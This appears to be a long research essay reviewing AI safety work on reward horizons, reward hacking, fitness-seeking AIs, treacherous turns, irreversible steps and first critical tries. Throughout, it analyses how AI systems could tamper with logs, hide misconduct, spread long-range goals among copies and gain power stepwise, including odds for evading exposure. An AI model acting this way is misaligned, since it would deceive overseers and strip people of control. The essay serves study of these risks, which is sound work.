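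They also admit that short horizons aren't guaranteed to prevent long hacks, since an agent could find one by accident if the preparation for it happened to earn reward immediately. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate search, because few long hacks should have preparations that also look good in the short term. A longer horizon isn't always more effective, either. In one small example they constructed, an agent that optimises one step ends with 91 points and an agent that optimises two steps ends with −91.

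That expectation is reasonable for blocking a camera, which has no other use. It is less reassuring for gaining power, because each of the hospital buyer's fifty requests soon brought a benefit. An overseer who judged each request only by whether it would speed up deliveries would approve all fifty, and MONA would train the buyer to keep asking. To prevent this, the overseer would need the foresight that the buyer lacks, and would have to withhold approval on seeing where the requests were leading.

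When a hack does need unrewarded preparation, its length matters. Farquhar and colleagues also trained agents to optimise over several steps at once, and the camera hack became more common as the number of steps grew. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, it could optimise over more steps before it began to hack. Developers could in principle choose a horizon long enough for useful work but too short for the hack, but they would have to guess how long an unknown hack takes.

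Little follow-up work has tested this on realistic tasks. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera environment with approval from learned models, which is closer to what developers would have. The best run produced no hacks, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the low figure to too little training. An agent that rarely pushes a box into a hole has had little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacks is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe.

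*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much coding agents hack their reward on programming tasks of different sizes, using a gap that the agents' ordinary validation scores don't reveal. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. More capable models had smaller gaps, but the gaps didn't disappear. Program size is only a rough stand-in for the reward horizon, and *SpecBench* attributes the growth in the gap mainly to the larger number of parts that have to work together.

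### Seeking reward on one action or on a whole episode

Training strengthens behaviour, but systems with different motives can behave the same way in training and may act differently later. Learning to hack its reward can also change how a system behaves on other tasks. Heath cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which language models progressed from sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, to tampering with their own reward. Researchers have since asked what a system would pursue after learning to score well in such ways.

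*Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines systems whose aims are close to whatever training selects for. One kind seeks the highest return on its current action. A second seeks the highest reward on the current episode, which Mallen defines as all the actions that share a reward with the current one. A third seeks continued influence, meaning it tries to remain the system developers choose to use, even if it has to give up some reward.

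With one reward at the end and no discounting, the first two kinds behave identically in training because every action has the same return. In the last row of the table above, that return is 9, which is also the reward for the episode. We therefore can't tell from this sort of training which motive it has produced. The two kinds can diverge if training judges different actions by different standards, as MONA does deliberately. Common technical limits on how much training can change the probability of any one action might do so accidentally. Discounting alone needn't put actions in conflict, since each action's return is still higher if later actions do well.

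These systems don't have to work out their best move from scratch every time. Mallen notes that a system could store most of the reasoning, much as a value function does, and still behave as though it sought return.

A system that cares only about the return on its current action would find takeover nearly impossible. It would have to gain control of computers, money and people before its next action, or else rely on later actions to complete the takeover. But when it chose each later action, it would care only about the return on that action. Once it gained control of the reward, it could assign all of it to the final action and none to the earlier actions that had made the takeover possible.

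Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift into town, but a selfish traveller has no reason to pay after arriving, and a driver who foresees this won't stop. An AI that chooses each action only for that action's own reward might also leave the risky work to its other actions, since the current action could then share in the benefit without the risk of getting caught.

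Nevertheless, these obstacles do little to reassure Mallen. An action with complete control of the reward could reward all its helpers while giving up almost nothing. Even slight regard for them, or a habit of accepting bargains that require little, might be enough for the actions to cooperate. But each of them would have to anticipate being rewarded later, so overcoming the difficulty this way requires foresight.

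A system that seeks reward on the episode has more room to plan a takeover, depending on how long it believes the episode is. If it builds one piece of software and gets its reward the same afternoon, it can hardly disempower humanity first. If it treats its entire deployment as a single episode, taking over might be a way to secure a high reward at the end. An episode can also include many conversations if they all contribute to the same reward.

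Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how developers might unintentionally create such an episode by continuing to train a system on its real work and crediting each action with its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. Actions months apart would then serve the same goal, and the obstacles to cooperation between them would largely disappear. One remedy is to assign smaller tasks, such as improving one stage of training with a limited budget, instead of asking the system to advance AI as far as it can. However, the systems would then work together less well.

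A long episode gives a system a reason to take over, but not the ability. Trial and error worked in the camera environment because the agent could repeat a 50-move episode many times. A year-long deployment provides only one result a year, and a successful takeover would end the trials. The system would therefore have to rely on value estimates from shorter tasks or predict the consequences itself.

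Mallen separates such motives from fixed habits that happen to earn reward, such as filling in the expected answers to faulty tests. He suspects the habits are less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and may break down in unusual circumstances. The hospital buyer's habits might break down in this way, but its authority grew even though it had no ambition.

### How a short-range motive can become a long-range one

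Systems that seek reward on one episode have some safety advantages. People can often satisfy them with few resources, and one copy would have little reason to protect another. A copy that monitors others for misconduct would normally report what it found, because reporting earns it reward. Such systems should also be easier to catch. Developers could test for them by honestly offering a system control of its own training on an isolated computer, since one that cared only about its present reward would be inclined to set that reward to the maximum.

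A system that sought continued influence would decline the offer, since the developers might replace it if it accepted. Reward seekers might also refuse because they didn't trust the developers, so a refusal wouldn't prove that a system was safe. Mallen worries that developers who keep training against the misconduct they notice will gradually remove the easily caught systems and leave the patient ones.

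Mallen's later analysis adds that motives may change after training ends. A company may run thousands of copies of a system, and only one has to acquire an ambitious long-term goal. This might happen by chance, or because someone gave that copy a very ambitious task. A copy that had hidden a mistake might also have to hide the cover-up, and so acquire a lasting interest in not being found out. Another might notice that nobody was rewarding it any more and start to reconsider its goals.

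The new goal could then spread through shared memory files, messages, software that several copies use, or further training. Long-range goals have an advantage in spreading because a copy with a goal for the next decade gains allies by changing the goals other copies will have next month, while a copy whose goal is high reward today gains nothing by doing so. As an example of a trait spreading, Mallen cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

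A system that seeks influence could also come to pursue longer-term aims once it has what it wants in the short term. Suppose 95% of its concern is with staying in use this month and 5% with its influence over later years. Once the developers have deployed it and it can do little more to secure its place, the 5% may determine most of its remaining choices, even though it has acquired no new goal.

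Mallen considers the spread of such goals the most plausible way for an AI system to cause an immediately catastrophic loss of control from within its own company, though he calls all the current ways implausible and says much of his analysis might be wrong. The Grok episode shows that a manner of speaking can spread, but a plan to gain power requires much more coordination.

Continued training on real work could increase this risk by turning a deployment into one long episode, as described above. But it reduces the risk by giving copies less freedom to drift, since their behaviour has to keep earning reward. It also makes the meaning of "reward" clearer to them, so they have less reason to reconsider their aims. An ambitious copy could still do its ordinary work well and depart from it only occasionally.

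A system that had gained power without planning could come to aim at takeover directly, as Carlsmith expects, for example if its motives changed during deployment. Tests before deployment could then have correctly shown that it had no such goal.

### Goals that people can measure quickly

Systems may also take control from humans without acquiring long-range goals. *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this could happen. He argues that trial and error is very effective for goals that people can measure easily over short periods, and much less so for others. For example, a system could try messages on a voter named Bob and keep those that made him more likely to vote for Alice. It could also build a model of Bob and search for the message that would work best.

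Neither method would help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the result would take years to appear and he might not know how to measure it even then. Similarly, a system can learn to persuade people or make them feel certain more easily than it can learn to give them knowledge or help them find out what is true.

For some time, people could notice when a measure had gone wrong and replace it with a better one. As the economy came to depend on more of these systems, choosing better measures would become too complicated for unaided humans. They would hand over that work to trial and error as well, again with a measurable goal. Eventually, Christiano argues, large numbers of systems pursuing simple goals would together oppose serious attempts to correct the problem.

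The hospital buyer fits this account closely. Managers can measure delivery times within days, but nobody measures daily whether the country could still do without the buyer. The account also explains why a reward with a short reach could produce a lasting change in who has power, because unmeasured effects, such as the country's dependence on the buyer, accumulate while the measured results improve every week.

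One critic replied that developers can't easily use trial and error on tasks that take years, so they will probably teach systems to reason well on short tasks and then have them apply that skill to long ones. A system that understood the world through such general reasoning might have no special bias towards goals that are easy to measure. The disagreement is partly about whether developers will need long real-world tasks as training data to produce the most valuable systems. If general reasoning transfers well enough, Christiano's distinction matters less, but the same transfer would give the systems more of the foresight that a planned takeover requires.

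### Penalties that arrive late

Christiano made a further argument in response to Barak and Edelman, who had suggested that people could keep AI systems safe by giving them short-term goals. Suppose a business trains an AI system to write software and judges the software by how well it seems to run. Some versions of the system learn to hide faults, alter the logs or discard users' complaints. Months later, the business learns of this from customers who have left and penalises the behaviour in further training.

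The penalty extends the reward horizon from the day of the work to the day of the discovery. Training could then produce a system that doesn't tamper, or one that cares about what people will find months later and so tampers only when it expects to escape discovery for longer. In the second case, an attempt to correct short-term misconduct would have lengthened the system's goal horizon.

Christiano illustrates this with a population in which 5% of systems have long-term goals and the other 95% have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them. Suppose there are 100 systems, and each round of penalties eliminates half of the remaining tamperers but none of the five long-term systems, which behave well whenever they might be caught. After five rounds, about three tamperers are left, so the long-term systems have grown from 5% to more than 60% of the population, even though the training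 tasks did not need to get longer.

If twenty of the original hundred systems were honest and never tampered, the penalties would spare them too, and after five rounds they would greatly outnumber the five with long-term goals. Whether late penalties lead to honest systems or patient ones therefore depends on which kind training produces more easily, which the argument doesn't establish. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that tampering had about a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

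He also described how long-term goals could arise without late penalties. A system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, because doing so would keep developers from changing the goal. Many long-term goals would therefore produce good performance, while only a narrow set of short-term goals would. Edelman answered that this would have to happen very consistently to defeat the case for expecting short-term systems. Mallen gives another reason for doubt. If training never requires the long-term reasoning behind the good performance, that reasoning may fade and leave a system that simply seeks reward.

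Edelman mainly objected that the argument about late penalties requires businesses to ignore the danger Christiano described. A company that uses a deceptive AI system is in much the same position as one that employs a dishonest accountant, and companies spend a lot to avoid hiring dishonest accountants. Another participant compared the problem to climate change, where those who cause the harm suffer little of it. Edelman accepted that the argument would be convincing if outsiders suffered nearly all the harm, but thought that companies using such systems would suffer too.

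The other participant replied that businesses would respond to each failure with whatever made it disappear. Further training might stop the visible accounting fraud, and the company would have little reason to check whether the system had become honest or was just careful not to get caught. Antibiotics are overused in a similar way, since each prescription can make sense for the patient while resistance builds up elsewhere. Edelman's point is stronger for failures that soon cost the company money than for those a cheap fix can hide.

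It is weaker still when nothing has failed. The hospitals profited from each of the fifty changes and had no misconduct to investigate. Most of the harm fell on the country, which lost any practical way to do without the buyer. A business that carefully guarded against dishonest AI could still have made all fifty changes.

Edelman also asked why separate AI systems should end up in control together. If each tampers only for its own task, one may expose another, as Mallen's monitor does when it reports other copies, and problems should appear well before humans lose the ability to respond. Systems might ignore each other's tampering if reporting it earned them nothing, or cooperate if one could credibly promise the others a reward. Without such incentives, their selfishness gives humans some protection.

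That protection depends on separate systems that stand to gain from exposing each other. Fifty small extensions of one buyer's authority don't require an agreement with anyone. Christiano's concern about late correction also applies to these extensions. If people correct only the problems they can still repair when they notice them, the remaining problems will be the ones they can't repair.

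## Steps that cannot be taken back

A step in an attempt to gain power can be irreversible in two ways. It has a fatal failure if failing at it ends the attempt, for example because the owners find out and delete the system. It is a lock-in if succeeding at it ends human control and people who later regret this cannot undo it. Some steps meet both definitions, but most meet neither.

| | People can undo a success | A success ends human control |
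|---|---|---|
| The system can try again after a failure | The buyer asks for a higher spending limit | The buyer's managers consider letting the last clerks go |
| A failure ends the attempt | The buyer hides a loss that would get it replaced | The profit-maximising planner tries to seize its owners' accounts |

The hospital buyer could make all fifty of its changes without risking a fatal failure. If the managers decide to keep the last clerks, the buyer carries on as before, and the question may come up again next year. If they let the clerks go, the country may lose its only way of doing without the buyer, though the decision looks to everyone involved like another sensible saving.

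A lock-in often holds because reversing it would take too long or cost too much. The country could train new clerks, but if that takes three years and the hospitals have three weeks of supplies, the hospitals can't manage without the buyer in the meantime.

### Failures that end the attempt

In the earlier fifty-step example, each attempt at a step worked 95% of the time. Suppose the system can now retry as often as it likes unless a failure is fatal. If p is the chance that an attempt works and f is the share of failures that are fatal, the chance of completing n steps is

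( p / (p + (1 − p) f) )^n

Now add one step that the system can't test or practise, with even odds of success and no second attempt.

| Share of failures that are fatal | Chance of completing all fifty steps | Chance with the untestable step added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| One in twenty | 88% | 44% |
| One in five | 59% | 30% |
| One in two | 27% | 14% |
| All | 7.7% | 3.8% |

If no failure is fatal, the system is certain to finish the fifty steps eventually, however clumsy it is. The untestable step halves the overall chance of success in every row. Better feedback on the other fifty steps cannot raise that chance above 50%, because only better knowledge of the untestable step would improve the odds of passing it.

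People who hand over authority face a similar calculation. If each of fifty changes has an independent 2% chance of being a lock-in, the chance that at least one is a lock-in is about 64%. The managers would see no warning in the delivery times.

### Why learning theory leaves out traps

In reinforcement learning theory, a trap is a set of states that an agent can't leave once it enters. Most results assume that there are no traps. Some assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, and others assume that it returns to the start after each episode.

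These assumptions are hard to avoid. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which. Trying one would reveal the answer, but too late to change the outcome. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

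Some researchers therefore use a more lenient standard, which requires only that an agent eventually do as well as it still can from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets this standard, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this standard requires a dangerous amount of exploration.

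Their main theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The second is that the agent's actual environment contains no "heaven", which means that the value of its future never approaches the value of receiving maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible, roughly, when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than negligible probability.

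The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof depends on worlds that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions seven times with poor results. Some computable world matches everything it has seen so far, but in that world the eighth try brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never made the eighth try would do badly there, and the guarantee has to hold in every computable world. So the agent must keep trying every computable course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each try at something dangerous has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance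 of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and falls towards zero as the tries continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time. With such an agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

Because the theorem applies to any event, it covers both a permanent shutdown by humans and a permanent takeover by the agent. If the shutdown came first, it would prevent the takeover. The theorem doesn't establish which would come first, but an agent that tried everything would presumably find many ways to alarm people before it found a way to defeat them. Blind exploration is therefore a poor way to achieve a takeover when a single failure can lead to permanent shutdown.

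The theorem describes behaviour as time goes to infinity, and a practical system need not aim for such a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. It can press a button that always gives a reward of 0.5, or one that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. It values a reward one step later 90% as much as the same reward now.

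On the first turn, trying the uncertain button has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. If it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better if it uses only the safe button from then on. It may miss a large reward, but it also avoids any other effects that repeated tries might have had on it.

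The hospital buyer is closer to this cautious agent than to one that tries everything. It repeats what worked last time, so it's unlikely to discover a strange and dangerous route to power. But this caution doesn't protect against a lock-in, which the buyer can reach by repeating familiar requests.

### Asking before acting

An agent that can't safely find something out for itself could ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often it would need to ask. In each of T rounds, the agent sees its situation x and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff μ for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's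 chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus its own.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, there is some number L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Being able to ask the mentor questions is not enough by itself. By the paper's first theorem, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

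Many tiny risks can add up to near-certain catastrophe. Suppose the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in another. With L equal to 1, each wrong action in the paper's construction adds an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that has asked about only a hundred sections must guess in the rest, and about half its guesses will be wrong. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

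The second theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that isn't too varied. More exactly, the class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two standard measures of how many combinations of answers its policies can produce. In the VC case, the situations must also arise with some randomness, so that an opponent can't choose them precisely. For two possible actions and situations described by n numbers, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm with these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

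regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both shrink to zero. The algorithm mostly follows what it has learned and asks when a situation is too different from those it has asked about. Over a million rounds with n equal to 1, the formulas give a regret of 0.01, and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With n equal to 10, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions, so the guarantee improves very slowly when situations can differ in many ways.

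Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Under standard learning assumptions and the same assumption about similar situations, they prove that some algorithm can make both the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help approach zero. They measure the shortfall against a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it loses from then on counts toward the shortfall.

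An AI attempting a planned takeover would have trouble finding a mentor, because nobody has done it before and few people would help. The hospital buyer already has mentors in its managers. When it asks them for a higher limit and they refuse, it avoids a step that would have made them replace it. Asking for permission is therefore a good substitute for predicting which failures would be fatal.

Relying on a mentor is a much worse safeguard against lock-ins. In all these results, the agent does about as well as its mentor, who may be far from perfect, so managers who don't see a lock-in coming can't teach the buyer to avoid it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that leaves all its exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, performs at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor can't be trusted to recognise danger, they prefer this arrangement to one in which the mentor only vetoes actions.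 People may fail to recognise a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions when a machine proposes it, even if they would never carry it out themselves. The hospital managers have the weaker arrangement, since they only approve or refuse.

### What it is worth to wait

It can be better to delay an irreversible decision even if it looks profitable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed this argument for choices such as whether to build on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets it out with two periods. In the first, someone chooses whether to develop the land without knowing the later benefits. By the second, the benefits are known, but nobody can reverse development that has already happened.

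Suppose the hospital managers are deciding whether to let the last clerks go. Doing it now saves £3 million this year. Next year, there is an 80% chance that the buyer proves dependable and the hospital gains £10 million, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and the hospital loses £20 million. The expected gain next year is £4 million, so the total expected gain from letting the clerks go now is £7 million.

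If the managers wait, they save nothing this year. But they can watch the buyer and let the clerks go next year only if it has proved dependable. Waiting is therefore worth 80% of £10 million, or £8 million, and they should wait. Without the chance to learn, waiting would be worth only £4 million. The difference of £4 million is the quasi-option value:

E[ max(keep, let go) ] − max( E[keep], E[let go] )

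Here "keep" and "let go" stand for next year's results. The quasi-option value is never negative, because on average, choosing after learning the facts can't be worse than choosing before. As the OECD points out, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. It doesn't require any dislike of risk.

Economists also use a related measure from the theory of investment, which Fisher argued was equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, from the investment measure, which is the net value of waiting when learning is possible. In the example, the net value is only £1 million (£8 million minus £7 million), so a manager who added the full £4 million to the case for waiting would overstate it.

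The argument is also more complicated when the choice is one of degree, such as how many clerks to keep. Several economists found conditions under which the prospect of learning could justify a larger initial commitment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that some of those conditions were too strict and that the case for keeping options open holds widely. They accept two exceptions but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice.

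A much greater practical difficulty is that the managers have to know that the decision is irreversible. If they believe they could rehire the clerks next year at no cost, they will value letting the clerks go now at £11 million (£3 million plus £8 million), compared with £8 million for waiting, so they will go ahead. Their arithmetic is correct, but they are wrong about being able to rehire the clerks, and nothing in the buyer's daily results would show them that.

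A planning AI for which failure would be fatal would also have reason to wait and learn, but its opportunity might not last. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success now and would have an 80% chance after a year of study. If its developers have a 5% chance of replacing it each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting the year. Waiting then gives it a 43% chance of success overall, so acting immediately is better.

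A system could learn to recognise some irreversible steps from experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the records, the system probably cannot return from the second to the first. A system could learn this way that a broken vial stays broken. The method would be less useful for judging whether a country could reverse the dismissal of its last purchasing clerks, because the records might contain no earlier case.

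### A game in which the shopkeeper comes back

In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own ends once it is too strong for anyone to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in 2014. Such a turn seems to require planning, so researchers have built small games to test whether a simple learner could make one too.

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016) uses characters from a Zelda video game. An agent earns hearts by bringing crystals to a shopkeeper, who has a machine that makes hearts. The agent would get more hearts by using the machine directly, so the shopkeeper surrounds it with ice. A bow found on the map can break ice. The agent needs the bow to reach some of the crystals, but can also use it to kill the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper has a button that kills the agent and returns it to its basic state with fewer hearts.

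The agent can fail, lose some hearts and start again, but the shopkeeper's death is final. If each hidden attempt had a 1% chance of success and the shopkeeper caught all the others, the agent would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. Armstrong points out that precautions make misbehaviour harder but its consequences worse. Before there was any ice, the agent could have walked to the machine and the shopkeeper would have survived.

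Armstrong then supposes that the agent evolves. The shopkeeper copies the versions that please him and shuts down those that look dangerous. The agent gets crystals faster by being rude to other characters, but the shopkeeper takes rudeness as a bad sign. The versions that do best are rude in ways he can't detect. Over time, this selects for better and better concealment, until some version has both a dangerous aim and the power to act on it. The early versions don't need a motive to deceive. The argument is a chain of seven assumptions, including that the shopkeeper can't follow everything the agent does, and Armstrong doesn't test it with an experiment.

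Michaël Trazzi turned the model into a program, which *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent's bow kills the shopkeeper only half the time during the first 100 steps, but never misses after that. The agent loses about ten hearts if it misses, and about a hundred if it tries to use the machine while the shopkeeper is alive.

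Trazzi used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The trained agent collected crystals for 100 steps, then killed the shopkeeper and took over the machine. It had no model of the shopkeeper and no concept of deceiving him. It could learn when to shoot only because every episode began with the shopkeeper alive. Without resets, it might not have had another chance after a bad miss, and it would have had nothing more to learn after a successful shot.

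Ashcraft and colleagues also found that the agent had memorised an exact sequence of actions and failed completely if they changed its starting position. They then tried PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network. They randomised the positions and adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper always brought a higher reward once the agent had the better bow. The network still stopped exploring once it had learned to collect crystals, and it never found the turn.

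The behaviour was easy to produce when the researchers rewarded it directly. They trained networks on two sets of games at once. In one set, the agent never had the better bow and earned reward only for crystals. In the other, it always had the better bow and earned reward only by killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They then tested the agents in games where the better bow appeared partway through. Agents trained by PPO switched behaviour correctly in 75% to 88% of these games, depending on the training version.

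The network could therefore represent the turn, and the difficulty was in discovering it. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest several reasons why PPO failed, including the rarity of the important events and the small penalty for every step. A better-tuned algorithm might succeed. The result is also weak evidence about language models, which have been trained on many accounts of betrayal and wouldn't have to discover the idea by chance.

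### Substitutes for foresight

Humans have sometimes succeeded at complicated things on the first real attempt. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example and explains that people usually manage this by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one. An AI system could practise the same way, as the hospital buyer does when it wins over reluctant managers.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's assumption about similar situations suggests how far practice can help. If L is 0.1 and the real case is one unit away from the rehearsal, borrowing the best action from the rehearsal lowers the chance of survival by at most ten percentage points. At ten units away, the limit is 100 points, so the assumption guarantees nothing. A struggle with a national government differs from a dispute with one hospital in many ways, including that a government can change the law.

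The system doesn't need to rehearse a lock-in, since lock-ins succeed in the same way as ordinary steps. But people could use rehearsals to find lock-ins. The managers could switch off the buyer in one hospital for a week and see whether the staff cope. If they do this every year, they will notice when the staff can no longer cope, while the other hospitals are still running normally.

Simulation allows practice without real consequences. A system that tests an action in a simulator before taking it is still using foresight, because it is predicting the consequences. But developers may have done the predicting for it. If they build a realistic simulation and train a system in it, the system can fail there thousands of times and start again, as Trazzi's agent did. It can then act in the real world from habit, without looking ahead. The foresight comes from the developers who built the simulator,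 and the system learns any mistakes they built into it.

The same applies to testing AI systems in simulated worlds. In the online discussion *Do we have a plan for the first critical try problem*, one participant worried that an AI might behave differently after leaving a simulation if it discovered that the real world worked on other principles. Another replied that developers would not have to release the simulated AI. They would use the simulation to improve their design, then use that design to train new systems in the real world. This avoids moving the same AI from one world to the other, but the design still has to work in conditions that the simulation may have left out.

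A system could also succeed without foresight by learning from others' failures. Suppose there are eight ways to attempt some step, only one of them works, and failure is fatal. A system that doesn't know which one works has a one in eight chance. But if seven others have each tried a different way and failed, an eighth system that knows what they tried is certain to succeed.

Trying eight ways in turn works only if the eighth still works when the AI gets to it. People also learn from failures, and after the first one they may make a change that blocks all eight. An AI benefits most from failures that people never notice or that they blame on ordinary faults. The first lock-in, however, may leave no one able to use the lesson. Another country could still learn from what happened, provided it had not already adopted the same buyer.

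Finally, many copies of a system could each attempt a takeover. Only one would have to succeed, so a failure that destroyed one copy wouldn't end the overall attempt. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about their theorem, noting that one might argue an agent hasn't really been destroyed if it has arranged for a copy to run on another machine.

The benefit of having many copies depends on what people do after one fails. Suppose copies try one after another, each with an independent 5% chance of success, and each failure has some chance of leading people to stop all of them. With no limit on the number of copies, the overall chance of success is as follows.

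| Chance that a failure stops every copy | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

If people always shut down every copy after the first failure, a million copies that try to take over in turn have no better chance than one. Trying all at once would avoid this, but copies that share a misunderstanding would then fail together. They would also need coordination or a common trigger to act at the same moment.

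All four substitutes can make a fatal failure less likely or less final, either by changing the situation so that somebody can fail and try again or by relying on someone else's predictions. None of them helps with an unprecedented, closely watched step that allows only one attempt.

### First critical tries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that humans must make AI safe on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from disasters, but if an AI with the power to kill everyone has the wrong aims, nobody will be left to improve the next design. On this view, success with weaker systems is limited evidence that stronger ones will be safe, because a system that can't yet take over has less opportunity to show what it would do if it could.

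Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four types. In one, which he calls unilateral, a single AI agent could take over.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic about what people can learn beforehand. They can study failures that don't destroy humanity, and they might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. He sees the possibility of useful practice as central to the disagreement, since those who worry about first critical tries doubt that AI allows the kind of practice that made the moon landing work. They doubt it because of the treacherous turn. If a system behaves well because it is weak, tests on weak systems don't show how it will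 behave once it is powerful.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a system that plans, since only a system that recognises its own weakness has a reason to wait. It's less convincing for the hospital buyer, which behaves the same way before and after it becomes indispensable. Tests on the early buyer would accurately predict how the later buyer behaves, but not how that behaviour affects a country with no clerks left.

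A planning AI also has a first critical try. It can't have practised taking over the world, and if it fails, its developers may delete it and train its successors differently. It has to judge its chances from indirect evidence, as people do when they judge its aims. A cautious planner might never try, or might keep looking for a route on which no failure would be fatal. The more carefully it avoided gambles, the more its route would resemble the hospital buyer's.

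One response is to keep the number of critical tries as small as possible. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this with the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It proposes that developers of early general-purpose AI give top priority to safeguards that would let them correct course if they found they had built or deployed a system with the wrong aims. Developers could then make mistakes and repair them, which would give people the same advantage that retries give an AI.

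For the hospitals, a bumper might be a small purchasing office that handles a tenth of all orders by hand. It would look wasteful in every annual budget, because it would be useful only for a decision the managers may never have to make. They would keep it only if they recognized that closing it would be a lock-in.

An AI that takes over gradually may never make a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure can't be undone. People still make one when they approve the change that they can't reverse. They don't know in advance when that will be, and because the AI keeps working well afterwards, they may not realize they have made it until they first try to switch the AI off.

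## How opponents respond to small steps

People can learn from the small steps a system takes, just as the system learns from their reactions. When the hospital buyer requests a higher spending limit, it finds out whether its managers will agree, but the request also leaves a record that an auditor or a worried minister could read later.

Suppose each of fifty steps has a 2% chance of exposing the system, meaning that someone sees the step and understands where it leads. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is the same as for lock-ins with those odds:

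1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Fifty independent steps that each have a 2% chance of exposing the system are as risky in total as a single leap with a 64% chance. Dividing the leap into smaller steps helps only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step. If halving a step's size cuts its risk to a quarter, a step one fiftieth the size of the leap is 1/2,500 as likely to expose the system, and fifty such steps carry a total risk of about 1.3%. If people ignore everything below a certain size, steps smaller than that carry no risk.

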